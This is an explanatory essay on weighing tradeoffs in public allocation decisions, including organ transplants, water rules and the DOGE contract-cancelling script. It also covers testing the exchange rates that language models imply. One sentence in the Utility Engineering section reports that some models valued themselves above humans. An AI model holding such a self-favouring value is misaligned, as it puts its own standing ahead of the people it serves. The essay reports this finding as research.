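|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | 11 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 2 | 8 |

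If the council tends to pick the middle option, it will choose plan 3. An official who wants to favor the town could drop plans 4 and 5, saying that this keeps things simple, and the council would choose plan 2. Two more people in the countryside would then die each year than under plan 3, even though every plan on the shorter list is on the frontier and every number is correct.

Each of the infrastructure cases involved choices of this kind:

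- In San Francisco, the researchers removed timetables with high bus costs before policymakers started exploring. Anyone willing to pay much more for a better timetable could not have found one in the spreadsheet.
- In the Amazon study, the choice of environmental goals and of the area to analyze largely determined which dams looked good.
- On the Colorado, the agency rejected early proposals from both groups of states because it judged them unsuitable for operating the two reservoirs together. The alternative it finally preferred was not among the five on which the public had commented by the March deadline.

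These decisions can have good reasons. A district can't spend unlimited money on buses, and the Colorado agency says its final alternative drew on proposals from states and tribes. An agency may also offer many options for reasons other than openness. Berggren, an expert, told Aspen Journalism that the Colorado agency wanted a broad range of alternatives so that its legal analysis would cover whatever it eventually decided.

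A chatbot that proposes one option at a time has even more of this power, because its user never sees the others. Drossman and colleagues measured whether their simulated stakeholders reached the best timetable by their own standards. That is a useful check on a chatbot designed to serve its users, but a district would also need to test whether it steers different users toward the same cheap timetable whatever they ask for.

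The best protection is to let other people see and change the set of options. An agency can publish its rule for removing options, along with a list of what it removed and why. The Colorado analysis does part of this in an appendix on eliminated alternatives. An agency can also let outsiders add options and have the same software evaluate them. People entered 500 strategies for the Colorado, which shows demand for this, but outsiders would have more influence if the agency had to respond to the best of their strategies. An analyst can also restore the removed options one group at a time, much like relaxing the constraints on a curve. No experiment in these cases compares the remedies, so the argument for them rests mostly on how easily hidden screening can change the result.

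### Decisions that leave no time to look

Some decisions, such as where to send an ambulance, must be made too quickly for anyone to study a frontier. For these, officials can choose a policy from the frontier in advance and have staff or software apply it to each case. The lung committee similarly chose its weights once, and the score now ranks patients whenever a donor's lungs become available.

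Chohlas-Wood and colleagues prove that when an office's only choice is whether to offer each client a ride to court, and every ride costs the same, the best policies set a threshold for each group. A client gets a ride if it would raise their chance of appearing by more than their group's threshold. Each point on the frontier corresponds to a different pair of thresholds, so choosing a point determines the rule for offering rides.

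Suppose officials look at the curve and choose a policy with a threshold of 12 percentage points for clients from a nearby district and 8 points for those from a remote one. A clerk can now decide any case in seconds. A remote client whose chance would rise by 9 points gets a ride, and a nearby client whose chance would rise by 11 points does not. The thresholds also reveal the exchange rate. Moving one ride from a nearby client at the threshold to a remote client at the threshold loses 0.04 expected appearances, so the officials have accepted one missed court date for every 25 rides they shift. (The example uses districts because American law forbids some policies that aim for equal treatment of groups defined by race.)

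A policy chosen beforehand covers only the situations its designers imagined, so it should include a procedure for others. For example, the Colorado framework lets the agency reduce releases to as little as 5 million acre-feet a year if forecasts show Lake Powell falling below an elevation of 3,500 feet, where low water threatens the dam's equipment. The agency must then consult the states and other parties about further steps. The framework also requires a review before each new set of rules, which gives people a regular chance to reconsider the tradeoffs without time pressure.

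## Asking people what the weights should be

Officials who pick a policy from a frontier apply their own priorities unless they have found out other people's. Preference elicitation means asking people structured questions to infer the weights they would put on each goal. The answers depend heavily on whether people compare attributes (such as urgency and distance), individual patients, or results for a whole country. Researchers have tried all three kinds of comparison for organ transplants.

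### Comparing attributes

The analytic hierarchy process asks people to compare attributes two at a time. For each pair, a person says which attribute is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9. Suppose someone says that urgency is twice as important as survival after a transplant and nine times as important as distance, and that survival is three times as important as distance. The answers form a matrix:

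| | Urgency | Survival | Distance | Geometric mean of the row | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 9 | 2.62 | 64% |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 28% |
| Distance | 1/9 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.33 | 8% |

The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. Dividing each row's geometric mean by the sum of these means gives the weights. The answers are not quite consistent, because two times three is six, not nine. The resulting weights are a compromise, with urgency weighted about 7.9 times as heavily as distance.

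These questions are quick to answer but ambiguous. One person may be comparing a day of life with a thousand miles, and another a year of life with ten miles. The weights will then multiply scales that neither person has seen.

### The lung exercise of 2020

The committee that designed the composite allocation score for lungs used this method to compare six attributes in 15 pairs. OPTN's *Lung Transplantation Committee Meeting Summary* (2020) reports that fewer than 200 people from the transplant community took part. When a committee member asked whether that was enough people to be representative, staff replied that the exercise wasn't a formal opinion survey and that hearing from informed people mattered more.

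The committee members did the exercise too. Staff then converted both sets of weights into exchange rates and compared them with estimates for the rules in force at the time:

| Exchange rate | Rules at the time | Committee | Community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of survival after a transplant that offset one day less without it | 2 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Miles that offset one day less without a transplant | 1.2 | 47 | 27.2 |
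| Miles that offset one more day after a transplant | 0.6 | 16.9 | 29.5 |
| Miles that offset one point of the old lung score | 5.7 | 243 | 184 |

The clearest result is that both groups wanted distance to matter far less. By the last row, they would have sent lungs more than 30 times as far for the same difference in medical priority. (The figures for the two groups apply only to long distances, because the proposed distance scale was not a straight line.)

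The groups disagreed about how to weigh survival before a transplant (urgency) against survival after it. The community weighted the two about equally, while the committee favored urgency even more than the old rules did. Most demographic groups put more weight on survival after a transplant, and none supported the old two-to-one ratio in favor of urgency. The organizations that recover organs from donors favored giving priority to past living donors much more strongly than others did.

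The wording may explain part of the disagreement about survival. The exercise defined survival after a transplant as living one more year, which almost every recipient does, so committee members saw little reason to give it much weight. They said they would have answered differently about long-term survival, which many community participants mentioned in their comments. The final score measures survival over five years instead.

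Seeing the exchange rates also made members doubt their answers. One found the distance figures unsettling and said the answers would have been different if the questions had included numbers. Staff had considered a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose between detailed scenarios, but believed it works less well with patients. Even the simpler exercise distressed some patients, who felt they were playing God.

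In the discussion, members could also call for dropping an attribute entirely, which the exercise's scale from 1 to 9 didn't allow. Someone who rates five attributes as equal, and each as nine times as important as the sixth, still gives the sixth about 2 percent of the weight. In an informal poll on urgency and priority for past living donors, 10 of 15 members wanted to remove the donor priority, though the final score kept it. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?*, a paper on software that assigns students to schools, objects more broadly that collecting individual preferences may hold back distributive justice, and argues that people need more expressive ways to take part.

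### Comparing patients

Another approach is to describe two patients and ask people who should get the organ. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors.

The researchers first asked 100 people which attributes a kidney policy should and should not consider. The most popular were age, health-related behavior such as drinking, and general health. Age came first, with 80 mentions, but the instructions had used it as an example.

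They then asked 289 other people to choose between patients who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. These attributes make eight possible patients and 28 pairs, and each participant judged every pair. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each patient i a score p_i so that

P(i is chosen over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

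Some of the results were:

| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, drank rarely, healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30, drank rarely, cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 70, drank rarely, healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 70, drank heavily, cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The model predicts that people would choose the first patient over the second 1/1.236, or 81 percent, of the time. The scores measure how consistently people prefer one patient, not how strongly, so, as Freedman and colleagues point out, saving the first isn't necessarily more than four times as important. If nearly everyone would rather save someone with eleven years to live than someone with ten, the score of the patient with eleven years could be a hundred times as high, even though the benefit is only a tenth larger.

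The researchers therefore used the scores only to break ties between sets of swaps that would help the same number of people. In simulations, about 62 percent of pairs found a match with or without the scores. But with them, the most favored kind of patient got a match nearly twice as often as the least favored. The scores mostly affected patients who were hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type.

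Replacing the scores with nearly equal numbers that kept the same order made almost no difference. So learning how people rank patients may be enough for breaking ties. A points score like the one for lungs needs more than a ranking, because its weights determine how many miles offset a day of life.

Freedman and colleagues advise against using their weights in a real exchange. Their online participants may not represent the public, and the two patient ages they tested are too few. People making such judgments should also hear from experts first, for example about the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission.

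### Comparing results for the whole system

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue that asking people about attributes or patients confuses means with ends. Giving one patient priority is a means to ends such as fewer deaths or fairer access, and its effect depends on who else is waiting. For example, the lung committee needed a simulator to learn how much weight would protect young children's access to transplants. Many people could say what transplant rate they would accept, though few could have guessed the weight needed to achieve it.

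The researchers therefore showed people two sets of national results and asked which they preferred, with "too close to call" as a third answer. The survey about rides to court also asked about results but offered a fixed list of policies. In this survey, which had two phases, each question depended on the person's earlier answers.

The first phase keeps track of every set of weights that fits the answers so far. It takes a set near the middle and presents two options that would tie under those weights, so either answer rules out a large share of what remains. Suppose there are only two goals, each scored from 0 to 100, and the weight on the first could be anything from 0 to 1. The person first chooses between gaining 10 points on the first goal and gaining 10 on the second. If they pick the first, its weight must be above 0.5. The next choice might be between 10 points on the first goal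 and 30 on the second, which would tie at a weight of 0.75.

This usually works quickly but can stall, so a second phase begins after 30 questions if needed. The software starts with millions of hypothetical results, spaced so closely that it can work out the weights from the person's favorite. The person ranks a small random sample of them by answering more paired questions. The software then uses the ranking to delete every result that can't beat the current favorite, and repeats this with new samples until few results remain. The researchers proved a limit on the expected number of questions this takes if the person's answers are consistent.

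Both phases assume that a person's exchange rates are constant. Without a restriction like this, the number of questions could grow exponentially with the number of goals. But the assumption means that the model can't represent someone who would refuse any policy below a minimum level of fairness.

Twenty-six people finished the survey, after an average of 39.8 questions each (the range was 17 to 74). The table gives one of the questions and the weights that the survey produced:

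| Result | Option A | Option B | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 9.7 | 10.4 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival of those without a transplant | 53.5% | 67.4% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Patients who get a heart within a year | 77.1% | 75.2% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate in disadvantaged communities | 62.6% | 57.2% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match | 26.0% | 26.8% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
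| Average miles per heart | 854 | 805 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The weights apply to scales such as 5 to 22 years of life and 0 to 1,000 miles. On average, then, people would accept roughly 500 more miles per heart for one more year of life.

Each person also answered 10 random check questions. The fitted weights predicted these answers much better than guessing would, getting 75.8 percent exactly right, or 80 percent after excluding "too close to call" answers.

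The researchers then tested whether language models could do better by reading people's written reasons. For the thirteen people who had given reasons, the fitted weights predicted 82.3 percent of answers and the best language-model method predicted 79.2 percent. That is a difference of only four answers out of 130 check questions, and at least two of the three language models were small. The test is evidence that the simple model is adequate for this purpose, but it doesn't show that written reasons are useless.

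### What the heart weights would change

Zilberstein and colleagues used the average weights to train an allocation policy on data from early 2019, then simulated it on the rest of that year. They compared it with the current American rules, a policy that simply picks whoever would gain the most years of life, and the best allocation possible with perfect knowledge of the future:

| Result | Current rules | Most years gained | Trained on the survey | Perfect hindsight |
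|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival of those without a transplant | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Patients who get a heart within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate in disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate for patients hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
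| Average miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Score as a share of the hindsight score | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The trained policy did better than the current rules on every result except distance, which rose by 20 percent. Someone worried about flights or damage to hearts in transit could object, since a heart lasts less than four hours outside the body. Survey respondents gave distance little weight, so training did little to limit it.

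Asking people accounts for only a small part of the improvement. The policy that maximized years of life without using the survey already reached 0.92. Using the survey mainly improved fairness, with higher transplant rates for both disadvantaged groups.

The gain in years of life is also the least certain figure in the table. It comes from statistical predictions, and the policies rely on similar predictions to choose patients. An error that makes a patient look promising can therefore raise both the patient's rank and the policy's apparent success.

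The ratios of 0.66 and 0.95 depend partly on where each scale starts, because adding the same amount to every score would bring the ratios closer together. The new policy closes about 84 percent of the gap between the current rules and perfect hindsight, a measure that doesn't depend on where the scale starts.

### Whose answers count

The heart survey went to academic communities. Of the 26 people who finished, 14 had doctorates, 16 were 35 or younger and 15 lived in the northeastern United States. The data don't show whether any of them needed a heart, had lost a relative who became a donor, or worked in transplantation. Another 22 people quit after an average of 8.3 questions, and the researchers excluded them. If people who found the choices upsetting or confusing were more likely to quit, the survey's average answers overrepresent people who were comfortable making them.

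A sample of 26 is also too small to settle the weights. The two largest means, 0.37 and 0.28, have standard errors of about 0.03 and 0.04, so even their order could be due to chance. The researchers note that 26 is comparable to the number of large American transplant centers, but that doesn't make the participants representative of those centers or their patients.

A larger sample wouldn't settle who should have a say. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) faced that question in *WeBuildAI*, when they designed an algorithm with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Shops and other donors call the charity when they have surplus food, staff choose an organization to receive it, and volunteers drive it there. Staff often chose whichever organization was convenient, and 20 percent of the organizations received 70 percent of the donations. The charity wanted to reach needier places without exhausting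 its drivers.

The researchers recruited staff, donors, volunteers and people from the receiving organizations. They did not include the people who eat the food, because the charity had no contact details for them and the researchers thought these recipients knew too little about how deliveries worked. Employees of the receiving organizations represented them instead. That is a serious gap, because a pantry manager may care about regular deliveries while a client cares more about whether the pantry nearby has any food. All but one of the participants were white. Eight of the original 23 left before the end because their schedules or jobs changed.

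The participants who stayed also decided how much each group's opinion should count. On average, they gave 46 percent of the votes to the charity's staff, 24 percent to receiving organizations, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors. Only three staff members took part, so each had about 15 of every 100 votes, compared with three for each person from a receiving organization and fewer than two for each donor. The participants gave staff more votes because staff know the whole operation. But staff put much more weight on travel time and the date of the last donation, while the other groups spread their weight more evenly, so the vote shares affected the balance between efficiency and need.

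### Answers that change with the question

Each participant in the food project first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organizations should get a donation, and software inferred a set of weights from the answers. In a later session, the participant wrote a scoring rule by hand. Lee and colleagues found that the same person sometimes expressed different priorities under the two methods. One staff member focused on travel time when comparing organizations but on poverty and income when writing rules. She chose the weights from her comparisons because she thought they better matched what mattered in practice.

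Neither method was consistently closer to what people believed. Of the 15 who finished, 10 preferred the weights the software inferred and 5 preferred their own rules. One man rejected the inferred weights even though they predicted 90 percent of his answers on new questions, against 76 percent for his own rule. He thought policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case reactions.

Such changes may mean that people are working out what they think. A volunteer who had sometimes favored large organizations and sometimes small ones decided, while writing a rule, that size shouldn't matter. An agency that asks only once will record the first reaction. The food project let people compare their two sets of weights on cases where the sets gave different answers, which is a good way to find out what people stand by. The process took four or five sessions per person over a year.

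The resulting algorithm did better than the staff on two measures when tested on records of 1,760 past donations. The half of the organizations that received the fewest donations would have had about 20 percent of the total, up from 5 percent, and the median trip would have fallen from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. But the study compared the algorithm only with the staff and with random choice. Weights set by the researchers alone might have done just as well, because any algorithm that checks every organization avoids the habit of calling the same few.

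### What an average hides

Zilberstein and colleagues combined people's answers by averaging the weights, which maximizes the sum of everyone's scores if each person's score counts equally. But an average can make a divided group look moderate. In the heart survey, the weight on patients who are hard to match had a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.16. Since weights can't be negative, most people must have given this goal little weight and a few a great deal.

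Suppose 26 residents of the hypothetical ambulance county take a similar survey. Fourteen put a weight of 0.9 on deaths averted in town and 0.1 on those in the countryside, and twelve do the reverse. The average weight on the town is 0.53, which suggests support for treating both places almost equally, though no resident holds that view. Plan P averts ten deaths in town and none in the countryside, plan R averts ten in the countryside and none in town, and plan Q averts four in each. With the average weights, P scores 5.3, R scores 4.7 and Q scores 4. The county therefore gets P, which averts no deaths in the countryside, but it would get R if two of the fourteen changed sides.

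The food project instead combined rankings with the Borda count. If there are m options, each person's first choice gets m − 1 points, the second gets m − 2, and so on down to zero. For plans P, Q and R, the same 26 residents' rankings give totals of 28, 26 and 24, so P wins again. But adding plan S, which averts three deaths in each place, makes Q win with 52 points to P's 42, even though nobody would choose S, since Q dominates it. Whoever draws up the list of options can therefore influence a Borda count without changing anyone's opinion.

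Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, warns that this problem can arise even when nobody chose to hold a vote. If people have different priorities for reasons the software has no data on, fitting a single Bradley-Terry model to all their answers amounts to a Borda count. The resulting rule may not match any one person's priorities.

AllotNet, a model for deciding who gets humanitarian aid first, is meant to avoid this by learning eight sets of weights and mixing them for each participant according to details such as country, language and assigned role. An agency could then see where groups differ and calculate the best policy for each before deciding on a compromise. Reaching that compromise still requires a method that the separate weights don't provide.

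Nowak tested the model on an artificial population with known preferences, which produced 104 million responses. AllotNet passed all 16 tests set in advance, though Nowak says two were weaker than their titles suggest. It recovered the order of the criteria perfectly but was less accurate at sorting people into their hidden groups, scoring 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. These results are useful evidence that the software can find the kind of preferences its designer planted, but they don't show what real people want. Nowak has not yet trained the model on real answers. Only 12 people had tried the survey before its launch, and six of them completed it.

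The survey scores every option on seven criteria. Nowak is withholding their names and weights until August 2030 so that participants don't learn how the survey works. This protects the answers, but it also prevents aid recipients from objecting to the criteria before then. The real study will be far smaller than the artificial one, with several thousand comparisons for each part of the sample. A single component of AllotNet would need about 118,000 comparisons by one guideline Nowak cites, so the study will compare AllotNet with a simpler statistical model designed for small samples.

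## Testing the weights a language model applies

A language model asked to rank applicants will do so even if nobody has chosen a goal or a weight. Its ranking is harder to audit than a points score because the model has no written objective and no single internal number that represents the weight on urgency. Its priorities come from its training text, its developer's later training and the prompt, so rewording a request can unintentionally change how it trades one value against another. An auditor can still infer weights from the model's choices in thousands of invented cases, which take little effort to run, but has to check whether those weights stay the same when the wording changes.

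### What one prompt treated as dispensable

In March 2025, Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, joined the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. The president had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, had at least 76,000. On his second day, Lavingia wrote a script that used an OpenAI model to label contracts "munchable" if the VA could cancel them. ProPublica, which obtained the code and the results, reported in June 2025 that the script had flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

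Lavingia's prompt, which Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reprints, mostly sorted contracts by their distance from a patient:

| Protected | Munchable |
|---|---|
| Direct patient care, such as a bedside nurse | Anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care" |
| Consultants whose work VA staff couldn't do | Work that staff could easily take over, such as call centers and recruiting |
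| Supplying medicines and maintaining critical medical equipment | "Soft services," such as healthcare technology management and research data platforms |
| Safety audits and nursing home inspections | Diversity and climate programs |

The prompt didn't specify how to weigh what VA would save by ending a contract against the care patients would lose. Its only question about price was whether maintenance seemed too expensive.

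The categories also overlapped. Hospitals often call the maintenance of medical equipment "healthcare technology management," so one contract could belong in both categories. The model flagged a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. It found none of the details it was checking for, so it treated the work as administrative. When information was missing, the default was to cancel. The model also flagged internet service for VA offices and many of the audits that the prompt protected. It received only about the first 2,500 words of each contract.

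Lavingia and his colleagues revised the prompt after seeing early results. ProPublica found that every correction dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag, not ones it had flagged by mistake. Correcting only one kind of error acts like a weight, because it makes a wrongly kept contract count for more than a wrongly canceled one.

Lavingia said that no contract ended without human review, and VA said its staff reviewed each decision several times. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that VA had since canceled, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used in cancer research. That overlap doesn't prove the labels caused the cancellations. Government Executive (2025) reported that two senators asked VA's inspector general to examine the role of AI. *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year* (Mordowanec, 2026) reports that the inspector general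 found VA had terminated 435 of the 2,210 contract actions under review, worth about $1.1 billion. Those figures cover the whole campaign of cuts, which began before the script existed.

The campaign also shows how rushed human review can be. Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026) reports that officials had less than 11 hours on February 21, 2025, to review 1,049 contract actions. The script can't have caused that rush, which came weeks earlier, but reviewers under such a deadline would have little time to question a model's label.

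### Unequal shares for little extra output

The VA prompt at least listed some priorities. To see what models do with less guidance, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 of them hand out work. In each of 63 simulations, a model assigned about 50 math or factual questions, one at a time, to 12 smaller language models of varying ability. It could reassign a question after a wrong answer. The researchers treated receiving a task as a benefit, like a job opportunity, and measured two things:

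- Efficiency is the return on investment, meaning the number of correct answers divided by the cost of producing all the answers.
- Fairness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone gets the same number of tasks and close to 1 when one recipient gets nearly all of them.

The overall score multiplies the two and averages the result over the simulations. The researchers also tested simple rules that involve no language model:

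| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: one of those with the best returns so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (highest-scoring model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.490 | 68.93 | 27.98 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5 High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

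Two simple rules outscored every model, and random choice outscored 15 of the 20.

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models favor total output at the expense of equality. The models did concentrate the work, but this produced little extra output. GPT-5 was only 14 percent more efficient than the rule that shared tasks almost equally, and about a third as efficient as the returns-based rule. DeepSeek-V3 did better than GPT-5 on both output and equality, so a planner who cared about only one of these goals would still have preferred DeepSeek-V3's allocation.

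The gap arose partly because some models relied too much on initial ability ratings and too little on how recipients actually performed. The models also saw only the three latest rounds, while the simple rules used running totals, so part of the gap may reflect missing information rather than the models' priorities.

Small changes to the prompt shifted the balance between fairness and efficiency. Limiting DeepSeek-V3's reasoning to a single sentence lowered its fairness from 0.59 to 0.45 and raised its efficiency. An agency that asked for shorter answers to save money could therefore make its allocation less equal without noticing. Threatening a penalty for inequality raised Claude Sonnet 4's fairness from 0.49 to 0.72 and cut its efficiency by about a quarter.

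The preference for output may not extend to other settings. The recipients here were programs answering quiz questions, and none of them needed the work. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) tested 11 models on ethical dilemmas about caring for patients with rare diseases. All 11 put justice ahead of other values, mostly treating it as equal shares. Equal shares could also be a poor policy, since a few very sick patients may need far more.

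### Stricter standards than people's

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 150 people who had judged the same divisions of property. In one example, four pirates split a treasure. One pirate values the whole treasure at $236 and their own share at $73. That share is proportional because it is more than $59, a quarter of the total. The division might still not be envy-free, because the same pirate could value another's share at $90.

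The researchers asked some participants whether their share was acceptable and others whether they would like to swap with another pirate. They counted refusing a swap as judging the share fair. The table gives the percentage of shares that each group judged fair:

| Question | People | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is your share acceptable? | 73% | 25% | 30% |
| Do you want to swap? | 31% | 46% | 26% |

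Most models accepted fewer shares than people did, unless the division was envy-free. Indivisible goods often can't be divided in a way that leaves nobody envious, so a model that negotiates for someone might reject a deal that the person would have taken.

The question a model was asked also influenced which standard it applied. Han and colleagues had another language model classify the written reasoning of three models. When a model was told only its own share and asked whether it was acceptable, its reasoning was usually about whether the share was at least a quarter of the value. When it was offered a swap, its reasoning was mostly about its own gain, unless the division was already envy-free. Two agencies may therefore get answers based on different principles if one asks "Is this award acceptable?" and the other asks "Should we move this award to someone else?"

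More advanced models did not match people's answers more often. The small Phi-4 matched individual people's answers most often, at 67 percent, while GPT-5.6-Terra matched 61 percent and the lowest-scoring model 55 percent. However, these judgments concerned a model's own share, and a model might apply different standards when dividing goods among others.

### Exchange rates between lives

Models' choices can also imply how much they value different people's lives. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred, with each pair in both orders. They then fitted a model in which the value of each outcome x follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The chance of choosing x over y is

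Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the means are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.18, for example, the difference is one standard deviation, and the language model should choose x about 84 percent of the time.

Fitted values like these yield exchange rates. If saving 10 people in one country has the same fitted value as saving 15 in another, the language model treats one life in the first country as worth 1.5 in the second. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' choices were more coherent. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled sets of three options formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They concluded that these models have real value systems and that some are troubling, including cases where a model valued itself above humans.

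In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether such values hold when the task changes. They presented the same kind of choice on its own and as part of writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. Across five models and 50 outcomes, the broad order of the outcomes held up, but the median change in exchange rates was a factor of 2.47. A change of that size could raise a rate of 1.5 to 3.7 or lower it to 0.6, and the lower rate would reverse which country's lives counted for more.

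Newer models may not be more consistent. In a related test, models ranked countries on qualities such as culture and democracy. The rankings from the most capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, varied most with the task. They differed significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons, compared with 15 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

Other recent work also finds that rankings are more stable than amounts. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), values fitted to some of a model's choices predicted an average of 94 percent of its other choices across seven models. But *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that no single stable set of dollar values could account for models' numerical judgments. Stable rankings may be enough for breaking ties, as in the kidney exchange study, but not for a points score.

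People aren't a perfect standard either. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) notes that people disagree about who should get a kidney and that their individual answers are unstable. But one badly worded prompt can affect every case an agency has, not just those heard by one inconsistent committee.

### A test to run before using a model

Since a published exchange rate may not apply to a new prompt, an agency has to test the model and prompt it plans to use:

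1. Write the policy down as numbers, including the exchange rates, any minimums and the facts that must not matter.
2. Invent pairs of applicants who differ in only one respect. Start with details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as names or which applicant comes first, then change those that should. Include files with missing information.
3. Set two attributes against each other, and vary one until the model changes its choice.
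4. Fit the exchange rate.
5. Repeat the test with different wordings, tasks and answer lengths, and with whole lists instead of pairs.
6. Compare the results with the policy, using a margin of error chosen in advance.
7. Run the test again whenever the prompt or the model changes.

Suppose a housing agency's policy is that having a child counts as much as six months on the waiting list. It invents a parent with one child and a single adult who has waited longer, and asks the model 100 times at each difference in waiting time. (If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the agency can vary irrelevant details.) It then repeats the test with a prompt that asks for the choice as part of an email to a caseworker. The share of answers that favor the parent might be:

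| Extra months the single adult has waited | Original prompt | Email prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 62% |
| 4 | 73% | 38% |
| 6 | 50% | 18% |
| 8 | 27% | 8% |
| 10 | 12% | 3% |

With m as the number of extra months, a logit fits the first column with the formula

P(parent) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(3 − 0.5m))).

The child adds 3 to the parent's score and each extra month subtracts 0.5, so the exchange rate is 3/0.5, or six months, as the policy requires. For the email prompt, the child adds only 1.5 and the rate falls to three months. With 100 answers in each cell, chance could easily move a share by 10 points, but not from 50 percent to 18.

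Requiring staff to use the original prompt might not be enough, because caseworkers write their notes in different styles and those notes are part of the model's input. The agency should therefore also test the model on the same applicant's file rewritten in several styles. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) gives examples of such rewording, including reworded versions of a choice between treatment programs in which "100 individuals are saved."

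The fitted rate can also hide a more complicated rule. A second child might add much less weight than the first, so the agency should test larger families and longer waits. If the model always chooses the parent, however long the other person has waited, it is applying a strict priority, and no exchange rate describes its rule. When the model ranks whole lists, the agency can fit the same rank-ordered statistical model that researchers used on the old lung allocation rules.

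Similar tests might have caught several problems with the VA script. Lavingia could have described one maintenance contract in two ways, deleted the details from a contract that VA clearly needed, and checked whether the model protected the audits on the prompt's list.

### Letting the model choose or having it lay out options

The main reason to let a model choose is volume, since nobody can read 76,000 contracts closely in 30 days. A model that applies one rule consistently would also be easier to audit than hundreds of officials, as Han and colleagues acknowledge.

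But an agency that has stated its weights precisely enough to test a model has little reason to let the model apply them. A formula can use the same weights and will give the same answer regardless of a caseworker's wording. Two simple rules outscored all 20 models on the benchmark, which gives this argument some support.

The language model could instead read case files and fill in the facts that the formula needs, such as the number of children. Mistakes here can be serious. The VA script read about 1,100 contracts as worth $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. But staff can find factual errors like these by checking a sample of files. In the VA's case, ProPublica points out, public databases already had the correct amounts.

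Some evidence also supports using models to find options. In Han and colleagues' study, when a swap could leave both sides at least as well off, every model made it more than 80 percent of the time, while people did so less than half the time. Finding such swaps, like removing dominated plans, requires no weights. The chatbot that proposed school timetables also did well, though only with simulated parents.

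A list of options can still steer a decision. Lavingia described his output as a list for VA employees with the munchable contracts at the top. The employees technically had a choice, but the list didn't estimate what veterans would lose under each cancellation. A more useful list would show the savings and the likely effect on care separately, and include contracts the model was unsure about. Han and colleagues recommend that a model also report which criterion it applied. An agency should check that report against the model's choices, because a different criterion may explain them better.

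None of these studies compares how the same officials work with a model's decisions and with its options, so the evidence for offering options is still indirect. An agency could test this on past cases by giving half its reviewers a ranking and the other half a set of options with separate results for each goal. It could plant the same errors in both and count how many each group catches under a realistic deadline.

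## Recording the choice and answering for it

An agency can test its weights and publish them without anyone having to defend them to the people who lose by them. For someone to be answerable, five things have to exist:

- a named person or body that made the decision
- a written statement of the tradeoff, with reasons
- a route of appeal
- monitoring that could show the decision was wrong
- a date on which the decision lapses or comes up for review

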